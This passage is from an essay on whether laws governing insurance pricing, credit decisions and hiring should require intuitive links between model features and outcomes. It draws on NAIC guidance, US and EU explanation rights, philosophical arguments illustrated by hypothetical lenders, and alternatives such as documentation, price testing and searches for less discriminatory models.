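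Asking about the direction of a feature's effect can cause problems, because the effect may correctly reverse when a model takes other features into account. NAIC gives the example of a characteristic with a relativity of 0.7 when the insurer looks at it alone, but 1.25 in the full model. A regulator might ask whether people with this characteristic tend to have others that lower their risk. If they do, the reversal may be correct, as the minus sign on weight is in the formula for children's ages.

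NAIC's 2025 checklists cover random forests, boosted trees and neural networks as well as linear models. For tree-based models, the insurer has to describe details such as the number of trees, their maximum depth and how the model combines them. It also has to give a rational explanation for each variable. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, objected that these models may contain thousands of trees and that documenting each one might add no insight.

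Insurance regulators ask for intuitive links whatever the type of model, but they do not require the model itself to be interpretable. An insurer can therefore submit a model that nobody can follow, provided it can explain why each feature is relevant. For a linear model, regulators can get both the links and an interpretable model, because the white paper also asks for every weight needed to calculate a prediction.

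### The industry's objection

An earlier draft of the white paper told regulators to ask modellers for their "basic, causal understanding" of how variables relate to risk. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, replied that this went well beyond the actuarial profession's standard and that causality is notoriously hard to prove. It accepted that a model's predictions should bear some resemblance to their subject, but wanted regulators to focus on the rates rather than the models that produced them.

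In March 2020, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade group, argued that the draft white paper would require insurers to show "causation/intuitiveness" although the law requires only correlation. It said that courts judge a rating factor by how accurately it predicts, that accurate prices let safer customers pay less, and that the legislature can ban a factor the public finds unacceptable. NAMIC also thought the white paper probably amounted to a regulation that had not gone through the legally required rulemaking procedure.

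By August 2020, the draft contained the sentence about causation being neither practical nor expected. NAIC also stated that the paper was guidance and could not change the legal standards for approving rates, and postponed any advice on how much causality should matter compared with correlation. The full association adopted the paper in April 2021 and kept the request for a rational explanation.

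The dispute resumed when NAIC drafted its review manual. In July 2025, NAMIC objected to the request again, arguing that people can interpret a rational explanation differently and that it could bring subjective bias into the analysis. In the notes on this objection attached to NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025), one drafter wrote that regulators wanted the item, and four others agreed to keep it. The task force adopted the manual on 4 November 2025 with no votes against.

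The revised checklists classify the rational explanation as "essential information", which NAIC staff want before they write a full initial assessment. Under the white paper, regulators would usually have asked for it only after something raised concerns. They expect the explanation to give a plausible reason, not to prove causation.

NAMIC makes a good point about subjectivity. An insurer that charged more to people who applied at night could suggest that they also drive at night, when it is harder to see. That explanation might satisfy a reviewer, but the request does not require the insurer to check whether these applicants drive at night.

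Correlation has a weakness too, since an insurer that tests many variables can find one that correlates by chance. The white paper gives the example of an insurer that tries 1,000 similar variables and picks the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance if the variable has no real effect. If none of the 1,000 variables had an effect and they were independent, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one would have a p-value of 0.001 or lower, and about 50 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value of 0.001 is much better evidence if the insurer tested only one variable.

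A plausible reason might help distinguish a real relationship from a coincidental one, but mainly if somebody proposed it before searching the data. A list of the variables that the insurer tried and dropped would help more, because it shows how many chances there were to find a relationship by coincidence. NAIC put this list at level 4, and the 2025 checklists include it among the items that reviewers only sometimes need. It would make more sense to ask for the list at least as early as the explanation.

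### Charging people for missing information

Insurers sometimes set a separate price for customers about whom a data supplier has no information. NAIC records that Michael McKenney, who represented Pennsylvania on the task force, objected to this practice. He described filings in which a customer was classed as "unknown" because the supplier's system was down or somebody had mistyped a name. In one filing, the supplier had no score for 45% of the policies. In another, the price for an unknown territory was more than 1,000% higher than for known territories, and Pennsylvania refused to approve the filing until the insurer removed that price.

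McKenney argued that if an insurer charges two customers different prices, it should be able to point to some difference between them. A supplier's computer failure is not a fact about the customer. The category for missing data may still predict claims if the data is missing for a reason, for example because records do not cover older vehicles. NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force August 11, 2025, Minutes* (2025) summarises the August discussion, in which the consulting actuary Roosevelt Mosley defended using variables with many gaps. He said that if an insurer drops a variable because it is missing for one customer in four, the other three get less accurate prices.

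Even a relativity of 1.00 for unknown customers may not be neutral. Suppose half the customers get a discounted relativity of 0.97 and half get 1.00. The average is 0.985, so an insurer that wants the same total income has to raise a basic premium of $1,000 to about $1,015. Customers with the discount then pay about $985 and everyone else pays about $1,015. A customer with missing data who gets 1.00 therefore pays about $15 more than before, as if the insurer knew that she did not qualify. McKenney recommended using the average relativity instead, which would keep her premium at $1,000.

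Pennsylvania also wanted insurers to ask customers for missing facts, or tell them what was missing, when the share of unknowns was more than very low but not high enough to make the variable invalid. Missouri thought the task force did not need to act, and the members agreed only to keep talking. Even if an insurer has a good explanation for why missing data predicts claims, that does not make it fair to charge a customer for the insurer's spelling mistake.

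### Reasons for refusing credit

Insurance regulators can see explanations that customers never receive. Michael DeLong of the Consumer Federation of America told the task force in August 2025 that policyholders cannot see which factors go into their risk scores, while borrowers can get their credit reports and correct mistakes. Credit law gives refused borrowers further information, but it does not require lenders to explain why a feature matters.

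The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot just tell an applicant that her score was too low. Selbst and Barocas identified three purposes for these notices: to let people know about the refusal, to teach them how to get a different result, and to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons.

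The official commentary on Regulation B says that a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". Under the commentary, a lender must disclose the age of an applicant's car if that was a principal reason for an adverse decision, even if the applicant does not see what it has to do with credit. The law therefore does not require understandable rules or intuitive links.

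Suppose the lender with the midnight scorecard refuses an applicant with high debts and no missed payments who applied at one in the morning. Its notice could list her debts and the time she applied. She would not learn that her debts counted 3 points against her and the time 2, or that she would have been accepted at noon. She might guess that she should apply earlier, but most people would probably try to pay off some debt first.

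The notices can be even less helpful when a decision depends on many features. Selbst and Barocas describe Taylor's hypothetical scoring system, which uses eight features. An applicant who falls one point short could have passed by improving on any of them, so in a sense all eight are principal reasons. But the Federal Reserve Board thought that more than four reasons were unlikely to help an applicant, so the lender would have to choose among equally valid reasons.

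The notices protect against discrimination mainly when a lender openly uses a forbidden characteristic, because the lender must then admit this or lie. A lender that deliberately uses a proxy for race can name the proxy without lying. But Selbst and Barocas thought the notices had probably kept credit models simpler. Those models also tended to use features with an intuitive link to default, such as past payments, although the notice rules do not require this.

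Advice from the Federal Reserve comes closer to requiring such a link. In 2017 one of its officials, Carol Evans, warned lenders that the risk of breaking fair-lending law rises as a feature's "nexus" with creditworthiness becomes more speculative. The hour of an application has a much more speculative nexus than repeated overdrafts, which are fairly closely linked to creditworthiness. The advice did not forbid lenders to use features with a speculative nexus, but they would be more likely to need a defence if they did.

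In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency were concerned instead that banks might lose money by relying on bad models. They told banks to check that a model was conceptually sound, monitor it and compare its predictions with what happened. They also wanted documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it worked and where it might fail, but they did not ask for an intuitive link between each feature and the outcome.

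In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew two circulars on credit. The first, from 2022, said that a lender could not excuse a vague notice by saying its algorithm was too complex. The second, from 2023, warned lenders not to pick a reason from the sample form if it did not reflect the real one. The withdrawal did not repeal the duty to give specific reasons. In November 2025 the bureau also proposed to amend Regulation B so that lenders would no longer be liable for neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. Without that liability, lenders would have less reason to worry about a speculative nexus.

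### A manifest relationship to the job

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a job requirement must have a "manifest relationship to the employment in question", which sounds like a demand for intuitive features. Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for certain jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants, and the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work.

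For a hiring model, the phrase could apply to the model as a whole or to each feature. On the first reading, an employer can defend the model with evidence that its scores predict job performance, even if one of its features is whether an applicant likes curly fries. The second reading requires the employer to justify that feature separately. Kim, like Grimmelmann and Westreich, would ask for more than a correlation in either case.

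The statute's text allows both readings. Since 1991, a worker who brings such a claim has generally had to identify the particular practice that causes the harm, but she may challenge the decision process as a whole if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. An employer that chooses a more readable model could therefore face a stricter test. An additive model shows the contribution of each feature, so a court might require the employer to defend the features one at a time, whereas it might only require an employer with a black box to defend the model as a whole.

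Neither reading clearly requires intuition, because an employer can use statistics to show that a relationship is manifest. The law also does not require an interpretable model. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination of this kind. The order did not change the statute, so workers can still sue.

### Explanation rights in Europe

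The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. Selbst and Barocas contrasted this with the American notices, which list the facts that mattered but not the rules. They read the European right as requiring a description of the rules full enough for people to exercise their other legal rights. In 2018, nobody knew how courts would interpret the right.

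The EU's Court of Justice gave an answer in February 2025, in a case against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract that would have cost her about €10 a month, because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet would not properly explain to her how it had reached this result, and argued that the details were a trade secret.

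The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that a company might comply by telling a person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it has to show that information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

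A European lender with the midnight scorecard could therefore tell the refused applicant that it would have accepted her at noon. This is more useful than an American notice that lists only her debts and the hour. But she has no right to learn why people who apply at night should be worse risks. The Court's standard requires an understandable account of how a company used someone's data, but not intuitive links or a model simple enough for the applicant to work through.

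Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Like the data protection right, it is a right to understand the decision and does not depend on whether the features make intuitive sense.

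The EU passed the act in 2024 and set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind until as late as December 2027. The proposal would not change Article 86's start date, but it would delay the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Until those rules apply, a refused applicant may find it hard to prove that Article 86 covers her case.

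## Whether intuitiveness is a means or an end

Whether the law should demand intuitive links more often depends on why they matter. If people want them only to tell sound decisions from unsound ones, a lender does not need them when it can show by other means that its decisions are sound. If they matter for another reason, a lender could wrong the people it refuses even if its model is valid, fair and well tested.

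Selbst and Barocas argued roughly as follows:

1. People ask for intuitive links because they want to know whether a decision has a sound basis.
2. Intuition gives no verdict on relationships that are merely strange, and some of these are sound.
3. People can assess some strange relationships in other ways, for example by asking the developers why they built the model as they did.
4. Anyone who insists on intuitive links will therefore reject some sound models that people could have recognised as sound.

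Demanding intuitive models may hurt the people the demand is meant to protect. Selbst and Barocas warned that a ban on unintuitive models that disproportionately harm a protected group could keep the harm in place. Suppose a lender's conventional model refuses 30% of Black applicants and 15% of white applicants, and adding some unintuitive features would cut the refusal rate for Black applicants to 22%. The ban would apply to the new model because it still refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants, so the lender would have to keep the conventional model, which refuses even more Black applicants.

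The argument is weakest in its claim about what people want. Selbst and Barocas knew that people also value explanations as a form of respect and as practical help, but they treated both as separate from whether a decision is justified. If either gives people a reason to want intuitive links, showing that a decision is sound will not satisfy everyone.

### Missed payments and pears

Two hypothetical lenders consider the same 1,000 applicants. The payment-history lender refuses anyone who has missed three payments in the past two years. The shopping lender has bought supermarket records and refuses anyone who buys more pears than apples and does most of her shopping on Tuesdays. This pattern predicts default year after year, though nobody knows why. Each lender refuses 100 people, 40 of whom would have defaulted. Each lender's error rate is the same for men and women and for every racial group.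 Independent testers have confirmed all of this.

Both rules are easy to follow, so neither is inscrutable. The lenders are equally accurate and equally fair in their outcomes, but only one lender's rule makes sense. An applicant refused over pears may have a complaint that she wouldn't have if she had been refused over missed payments. If she doesn't, intuitive links are only a means to sound decisions. If she does, intuitive links either matter in themselves or help with something other than soundness.

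An applicant rejected because of her shopping might complain that a lender using payment history would have accepted her. Suppose each lender rejects 100 people, including the same 30. Then 70 people lose a loan only because of their shopping, and a different 70 only because of missed payments. The second group could complain that the lender using shopping data would have accepted them.

She might also object that the comparison is unfair, because equal outcomes don't show that pears are a justified basis for refusing a loan. This is reasonable, but she then has to explain what is wrong with using pears, beyond repeating that they make no sense.

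### Making sense of a refusal

In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, officials arrest and eventually execute a man named Josef K., who never learns what he is supposed to have done. Selbst and Barocas used the novel to illustrate the fear of unexplained decisions. They also quoted the legal scholars David Luban, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman, who thought that the law's legitimacy rests on the common good and wrote in 1992 that a central part of that good is "the moral intelligibility of our lives".

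An applicant who knows the rule about pears is already better off than Josef K., but she can't connect her refusal with anything that seems to bear on borrowing. Someone refused a loan over missed payments can connect the refusal with her own conduct as a borrower, and can regret that conduct or blame the employer who laid her off. The argument from moral intelligibility therefore gives some support to intuitive links as well as understandable rules.

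But the links have to be true. In the imaginary town with the discriminating managers, an applicant rejected for living too far away might assume the tiring journey was the reason and never learn the real one.

The argument may also apply to the people who carry out the decisions. Luban and colleagues argued that the horror of bureaucracy lies in a person not knowing what doing her duty may involve. A loan officer who refuses people loans over pears knows the rule and its purpose, but she doesn't know why it works any more than they do.

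Babic and Cohen made the related argument that to blame or praise someone for a decision, people usually need to know her actual reasons, which a post hoc explanation of a black box may not reveal. This argument supports true explanations, whether or not they are intuitive. Both imaginary lenders refuse people to avoid defaults, so an applicant who learns about the pears would find the rule odd but would not discover any ill will.

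Selbst and Barocas accepted that explanations have value in themselves, though they admitted that they lacked the space and expertise to discuss the argument fully. They added that this value doesn't automatically outweigh accuracy or fairness, and gives little guidance about what kind of explanation people need. In the case of the two imaginary lenders, choosing the rule about missed payments sacrifices neither accuracy nor fairness, so even a small gain in intelligibility would be a reason to prefer it.

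### Fair procedures, relevance and control

The psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known advocate of procedural justice, the idea that a legal system should treat people with respect whatever it decides. In Selbst and Barocas's summary, respect can involve transparency, consistency and even politeness. Tyler and others found that people may accept a proceeding as fair even when they lose, if they were treated properly. Tyler also argued that people who regard the legal system as fair are more willing to obey the law.

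The shopping lender could meet these conditions by publishing its rule, applying it in the same way to everyone and writing courteous letters. People might still feel insulted, which would give the lender a practical reason to avoid pears. But feelings about a procedure are an unreliable guide to its fairness. In the loan experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, people trusted a model more when they expected it to give them a loan.

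An applicant who calls the pears unfair may mean either that they are irrelevant to borrowing or that a lender should judge her on things she can control.

| Fact about an applicant | Does the link to default make sense? | Can she change it? |
|---|---|---|
| She has missed payments | yes | only by paying on time from now on |
| Her factory closed and she lost her job | yes | hardly |
| She buys more pears than apples | no | yes, within weeks |
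| She was born in March | no | no |

Job loss is an intuitive feature, but someone who lost her job when a factory closed can still object to being judged on it, because she didn't cause the closure. The shopper has more control than she does, and more than the borrower with missed payments, which will stay on the record and count against that borrower for two years. So a rule that admits only intuitive features does not ensure that lenders judge people on what they can control. If control is what matters, regulators should directly require features that people can control.

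Relevance is harder to separate from intuition. Pears are statistically relevant because they help predict default. The applicant presumably wants the lender to use something more closely connected to default, such as how she handles debt. But it isn't obvious why the lender owes her that if the prediction is equally good without it.

### Planning and challenging a decision

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model for identifying poor teachers, and the city used its results in deciding whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) discusses this case and argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them for "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, plan around them and challenge mistakes.

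Vredenburgh thinks the interest is strong enough to support a right to explanation where an institution, which may be a private company, has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it and makes decisions that seriously affect their lives. The right must also be necessary to protect the interest, and the burden it imposes must be tolerable. Decision-makers would have to explain what generally causes the outcomes that the rules reward, so that people can plan. They would also have to state the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can challenge a decision or influence a rule.

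An applicant can use the shopping lender's rule to plan, by buying apples, shopping on Wednesdays and applying again. But if the rule is public, many others will do the same, including some who are likely to default, and shopping habits will probably stop predicting repayment. The lender then has a motive to hide the rule or keep changing it. A borrower who responds to the other lender's rule by paying on time becomes more reliable in the way that lender cares about. Selbst and Barocas doubted that such a change should count as gaming the system.

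This is a practical objection to the shopping lender, which may be unable to both publish its rule and stay as accurate as its competitor. But it applies to any feature that people can change without changing their chance of repaying, however sensible the feature looks. If a lender favored applicants who own suits, on the theory that people with suits have steady jobs, unemployed applicants could buy suits. Vredenburgh's argument from planning supports using features that affect the outcome, and an intuitive link is only weak evidence that a feature does.

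People can sometimes plan without knowing the rule behind a decision. Credit Karma, for example, offers a simulator that shows users how certain changes would affect their credit scores. Selbst and Barocas thought such tools could give people a useful feel for a simple model, but worried that with a complicated one they would reassure users more than inform them. After a few tries, someone might infer a simple rule that doesn't hold in other cases. Selbst and Barocas also objected to treating such advice as a complete answer, because it makes the people affected responsible for avoiding bad results without asking whether the criteria for the decisions are justified.

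To challenge a decision, a person often needs to know only the rule used to make it. Vredenburgh gives the example of an Australian government program that looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It estimated their income for each fortnight by dividing their yearly income evenly. Suppose a seasonal worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second. The program would assign her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those for which she had correctly reported no income, and might then demand money back. Once she knows how the program estimates her income, she can use her payslips to show that the estimate is wrong.

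In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh argues that they cannot tell from a feature alone whether anything is wrong with using it. Somebody rejected because of her credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor one. She needs to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant.

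This argument comes closer than the others to requiring intuitive links, because it requires a reason as well as a rule. But a reason can be good even if people don't already find it sensible. The shopping lender could reply that it tested the rule on five years of loans and that the rule predicted default in every year. An applicant could not check that herself, but an expert could, and Vredenburgh proposes that people should have free access to experts.

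She would still find it easier to argue with the payment-history lender. She could show that two of her missed payments were the bank's mistake, or that she missed them while in hospital and has paid on time since. With the shopping lender, she could show that the supermarket recorded her fruit incorrectly, but she wouldn't know what circumstances might excuse buying pears. This is a real complaint, even though the two rules are equally accurate. Intuitive links can help people speak for themselves, which is a separate use from checking soundness.

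### What a lender should consider

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) argue that anyone who makes a decision about another person owes that person proper consideration. This duty covers both the evidence and how the decision-maker acts on it. They argue that automated decisions sometimes violate these duties, and that this counts heavily against using opaque systems.

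They also discuss whether a decision-maker may ignore available evidence. Suppose the applicant who buys pears has a letter from her previous bank showing that she repaid a larger loan early, and the shopping lender refuses her without reading it. She could reasonably complain that the lender should have looked at how she repaid her debts before turning her down, and its average accuracy would not answer that complaint. But a lender that used only income, an obviously sensible feature, could ignore the same letter. Her complaint is about what the lender left out, so replacing pear purchases with a more intuitive feature might not resolve it.

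Grant and colleagues also discuss evidence whose use is morally wrong. An applicant might think supermarket records are such evidence because they are none of a lender's business. The applicant could develop this objection using *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, in which Tae Wan Kim and Bryan Routledge reject the view that consent is a single, completed transaction. They think that view is especially inadequate when a company uses data for a secondary purpose.

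Intuitive links can also help people foresee how their data will be used, and so decide what to reveal. Most borrowers expect lenders to look at missed payments, but a person who joins a supermarket's loyalty scheme can hardly foresee that her fruit purchases will affect a loan. A lender could achieve the same thing by telling applicants exactly which records it wants and asking permission, though someone who badly needs a loan may not feel free to refuse.

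### Whether people explain themselves any better

Zerilli classes human beings with deep neural networks as systems whose inner workings nobody can follow. People nevertheless accept explanations of official decisions in terms of beliefs and desires, without asking what happened in the official's brain. For example, they may accept that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was sorry and she wanted to rehabilitate him.

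Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that people can predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli thinks an explanation of roughly this kind is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, as long as it also lets people track how the system behaves. If so, critics apply a double standard when they demand a complete account of a machine's workings but accept a few sentences from a judge.

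The objection is effective against the demand that people be able to follow every step of a model, but its implications for the pear example are less clear. An explanation could describe the shopping lender's model as trying to avoid defaults and treating pear-buying as a warning sign. That explanation has the right form and tracks the model's decisions perfectly, so Zerilli's conditions don't seem to require an intuitive link between buying pears and defaulting.

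On the other hand, if a loan officer refused an applicant for buying pears, her manager would object, and he wouldn't be holding her to a higher standard than a machine. But he would object mainly because loan officers don't normally have evidence that fruit purchases predict repayment. If she produced reliable records from thousands of loans, he might well change the bank's policy. A consistent standard would require both the officer and the lender that uses shopping data to produce their evidence, without requiring either to invent a theory about pears.

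The objection also doesn't settle whether people should ask less of machines or more of loan officers and judges. The duties that Grant and colleagues describe apply to decision-makers in general, so an applicant would have grounds to complain about a loan officer who ignored her letter as well as about a model that did.

### A complaint without a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. They reject, for example, a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision. According to a summary by MINT Research, with which both philosophers are affiliated, they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, but accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes.

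The philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that people have moral reasons for wanting explanations, but that the kind of explanation that would satisfy those reasons may be difficult or impossible to get from an automated system. Taylor considers evaluating the systems by their outcomes instead. By that standard alone, the applicant who buys pears has no special complaint, because the two lenders have equally good outcomes.

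That seems too quick, since the applicant can argue about missed payments much more easily than about fruit. But she can have a complaint without having a right. If a bank keeps her waiting for two hours without an apology, it violates none of her rights, but she is still entitled to be annoyed. Similarly, Karlan and Kugelberg could be correct about rights, and a lender free to choose between the two rules should still use missed payments.

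Lenders sometimes have to choose between a more accurate rule and a more intuitive one. Suppose the shopping rule improved, so that it refused only 40 people who would have repaid, while the payment-history rule still refused 60 and caught no more defaulters. Using the payment-history rule would then deny loans to 20 more people who would have repaid, in exchange for refusals that are easier to understand and dispute. Some of those refused might successfully challenge the decision, which would reduce the harm. If most could not, it is hard to see how the lender could justify the choice to them.

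## Other ways to assess the basis of a decision

A lender that can't explain why buying pears predicts default can still produce records of how it built its model, measure how the model treats different groups of borrowers, or test whether the predictions come true. According to premise 5, none of these methods works as well as checking that the features make intuitive sense.

### Records of how developers built a model

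Selbst and Barocas wanted developers to write down the choices behind a model, because the finished rules don't show most of them. One choice is what to predict. A lender that wants to avoid losses might predict default, while one that wants to maximise profit might predict the profit from each applicant. Developers also choose which data to collect, how to treat unusual cases, which features to try and which training program to use. Cost, privacy and a shortage of skilled staff limit what they can do. The record should describe these limits, the options the developers rejected and why they rejected them.

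It should also cover what people do with the model's output. One lender might automatically refuse anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, while another sends everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A third might use the same predictions to find people in neglected neighbourhoods who will accept a higher interest rate than their risk justifies. The third practice is plainly predatory, but nobody could discover it by examining the model. Selbst and Barocas also cite the Chicago police, who used a model to list the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime. The city sought funding on the premise that it would offer them social services, but in the end it only put them under surveillance.

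Selbst and Barocas suggested two ways to open such records to scrutiny. One is an impact statement like those that American environmental law has required since 1970. The developer would publish a draft, take public comments and then publish a final version. The statement would have to predict the effects of the chosen option and the rejected ones, including doing nothing. The other is a private record that a regulator or court can demand, since companies might refuse to reveal their strategy publicly. European data protection law already requires private assessments of high-risk data processing. In an American lawsuit, each side can obtain the other's documents and question its staff under oath.

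### A lawsuit over social-media data

To show what a record would add, Selbst and Barocas imagined a lender whose model uses applicants' social-media data. The data predict default reliably, but nobody can see why. Journalists discover that the model disproportionately harms Black applicants, and some rejected applicants sue. The lender then has to show a legitimate business need for the model, so the applicants' lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with creditworthiness.

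If only an intuitive link is acceptable, the engineer can answer little more than "the data says so", and the lender loses. She could instead make up a story, for example that people with low credit scores tend to have friends with low scores. Selbst and Barocas thought such a story might win the case, even though she would know it may have little to do with how the model works.

With a record, she can answer a different question, which is why her team used the data.

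| What the record might show | How it helps the lender | What the court still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The team tried the model with and without social-media data, and the data reduced the harm to Black applicants | Removing the data would make things worse for the people suing | Whether the remaining harm is acceptable |
| More intuitive features would have predicted as well, but were extremely difficult or expensive to collect | The lender had a practical reason for its choice | How much expense a lender should bear to avoid strange features |
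| The team looked only at accuracy | Hardly at all | Whether a better model was available |

Selbst and Barocas thought neither of the first two answers should automatically win the case, and they found cost the harder to judge. They admitted that some models would remain strange even with a full record, and that nobody could say whether using them was right.

The record can also help the applicants. Even if the lender proves its business need, the applicants can win by identifying an equally effective model that does less harm. They would struggle to find one without documents, but a good record lists the alternatives the lender tried.

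### Whether the records exist and deserve belief

Records are useful only if developers write them. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018), a computer scientist, called poorly documented development "remarkably common" and recommended scepticism about any system developed this way that significantly affects people. Kroll partly blamed the popular practice of releasing software early and revising it often, which gives developers little reason to stop and question their assumptions.

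Experience in New York City suggests that a legal duty may not be enough. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. The audits are also much narrower than the records Selbst and Barocas wanted. They compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, but need not explain any design choice.

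Developers who keep records may write them to protect themselves, and engineers can invent a justification in a file as easily as in court. It therefore matters whether outsiders can check the entries a lender relies on. They can't check a statement that the team hoped to reach neglected borrowers, but with the same data they can repeat a test that found adding social-media data cut the gap in refusals from 15 points to 9. Kroll noted that programmers often regard a program's tests as its best and most up-to-date documentation.

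Even an honest record covers only what the developers thought about. The builders of a pneumonia model could document every choice without realising that their hospitals had given some patients extra care.

### Testing the prices instead of the inputs

American lending law has traditionally focused on which facts a lender uses. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the law professor Talia Gillis argued that this approach fails for machine learning because a model can reconstruct a forbidden fact from permitted ones. She proposed that regulators test the prices a model produces.

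Gillis demonstrated the problem with an imaginary lender. She used records of mortgage applications in Boston in 1990, with more than 40 facts about each, to train a model on 2,000 borrowers and applied it to 2,000 others. The records showed which applications lenders had refused but not which borrowers had defaulted, so she simulated defaults with a model of past refusals and adjusted them to match published default rates. The results therefore illustrate how a model can use such data, but they don't measure the real risk of any group.

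The model did not use race, but it still predicted higher risks for minority applicants. When Gillis also removed the ten features most closely correlated with race, the gap between the typical white and minority applicant narrowed but did not close. Part of the narrowing happened because a model with fewer features distinguishes less between any two people.

Other forbidden facts were easy to recover. On the ranking measure from the furniture-shop study, where guessing gets 50%, the remaining information scored 84% for identifying applicants older than the local median and 90% for marital status. Gillis also reported that ordinary loan data identified Black borrowers better than their postal areas did, although postal areas are the best-known proxy for race. The printed scores, 79% for the loan data and 86% for the postal areas, show the opposite and may have been swapped, so this comparison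 is weaker evidence than the rest.

Some scholars would go further and allow lenders to use only approved features, such as those with a clear connection to repayment. Of the policies Gillis discussed, this comes closest to a demand for intuitive features. She objected that familiar features can be unfair. Credit scores, for example, have traditionally counted mortgage payments but not rent, so they miss evidence of reliability that is more common among minority borrowers. A lender that relied only on scores could not have lent to the roughly 11% of American adults who had no credit record in 2010, or to the further 8.3% whose records were too thin for a common scoring model.

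Her alternative has three steps:

1. The lender chooses its data and builds its pricing rule.
2. The regulator applies the rule to a set of borrowers, which it can keep secret from the lender.
3. The regulator compares the prices for different groups and decides whether the differences amount to discrimination.

The last step requires more than comparing averages. Suppose three-quarters of white borrowers have high incomes, but only a quarter of Black borrowers do. One pricing rule uses only income, and another also uses shopping records.

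| Average interest rate | White, high income | Black, high income | White, low income | Black, low income | All white | All Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone | 5.0% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Income and shopping | 5.0% | 5.4% | 7.0% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 6.9% |

Under the first rule, Black borrowers pay a point more than white borrowers on average, but borrowers with the same income pay the same. Under the second rule, Black borrowers pay 0.4 points more than white borrowers with the same income. The regulator can see this without knowing which purchases raised the price.

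The regulator still has to decide which borrowers count as similar. If it also compared only people with the same credit score, some of the 0.4 points might disappear. Gillis accepted that this is a question about who deserves equal treatment, which data can't answer. The process therefore still depends on human judgment, and perhaps on intuition. But the regulator has to state its judgment openly, and the lender may still use other features if they don't create large gaps.

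Regulators can also compare a new model with the old one. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published results from Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning and unusual data such as education. By Upstart's own analysis, its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. A regulator who inspected only the list of features might have objected to the unusual data and missed this benefit.

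Testing prices on a fixed set of borrowers doesn't show what happens after they receive the loans. Kroll gave the example of a lender that raises the scores of a minority group because its model has scored them too low. If the model can't distinguish the members who are likely to repay, the lender may lend to people who can't, and their defaults then hurt the community it meant to help.

### Searching for a fairer model

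If a test reveals a gap, the lender can look for another model that predicts equally well and does less harm, which American lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) explains that one usually exists because the models in a Rashomon set are about equally accurate but may make mistakes about different people. Finding the least harmful of these models is difficult, but with some effort a developer can almost certainly find one less harmful than their first.

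Suppose 800 white and 200 Black people apply for loans, and two models each decide 900 of the applications correctly. Both wrongly accept the same 40 people, and each wrongly refuses 60 others, but the people they wrongly refuse are different.

| | White applicants wrongly refused | Black applicants wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 36 (4.5%) | 24 (12%) |
| Alternative | 48 (6%) | 12 (6%) |

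The lender makes no more mistakes with the alternative, and it doesn't need to know why either model works. But it must check the result on new applicants, because a long search will turn up some models that look fair by luck. If a developer tried 100 unrelated models that all wrongly refused 12% of Black applicants in the long run, the luckiest would probably wrongly refuse only about 7% in a sample of 200.

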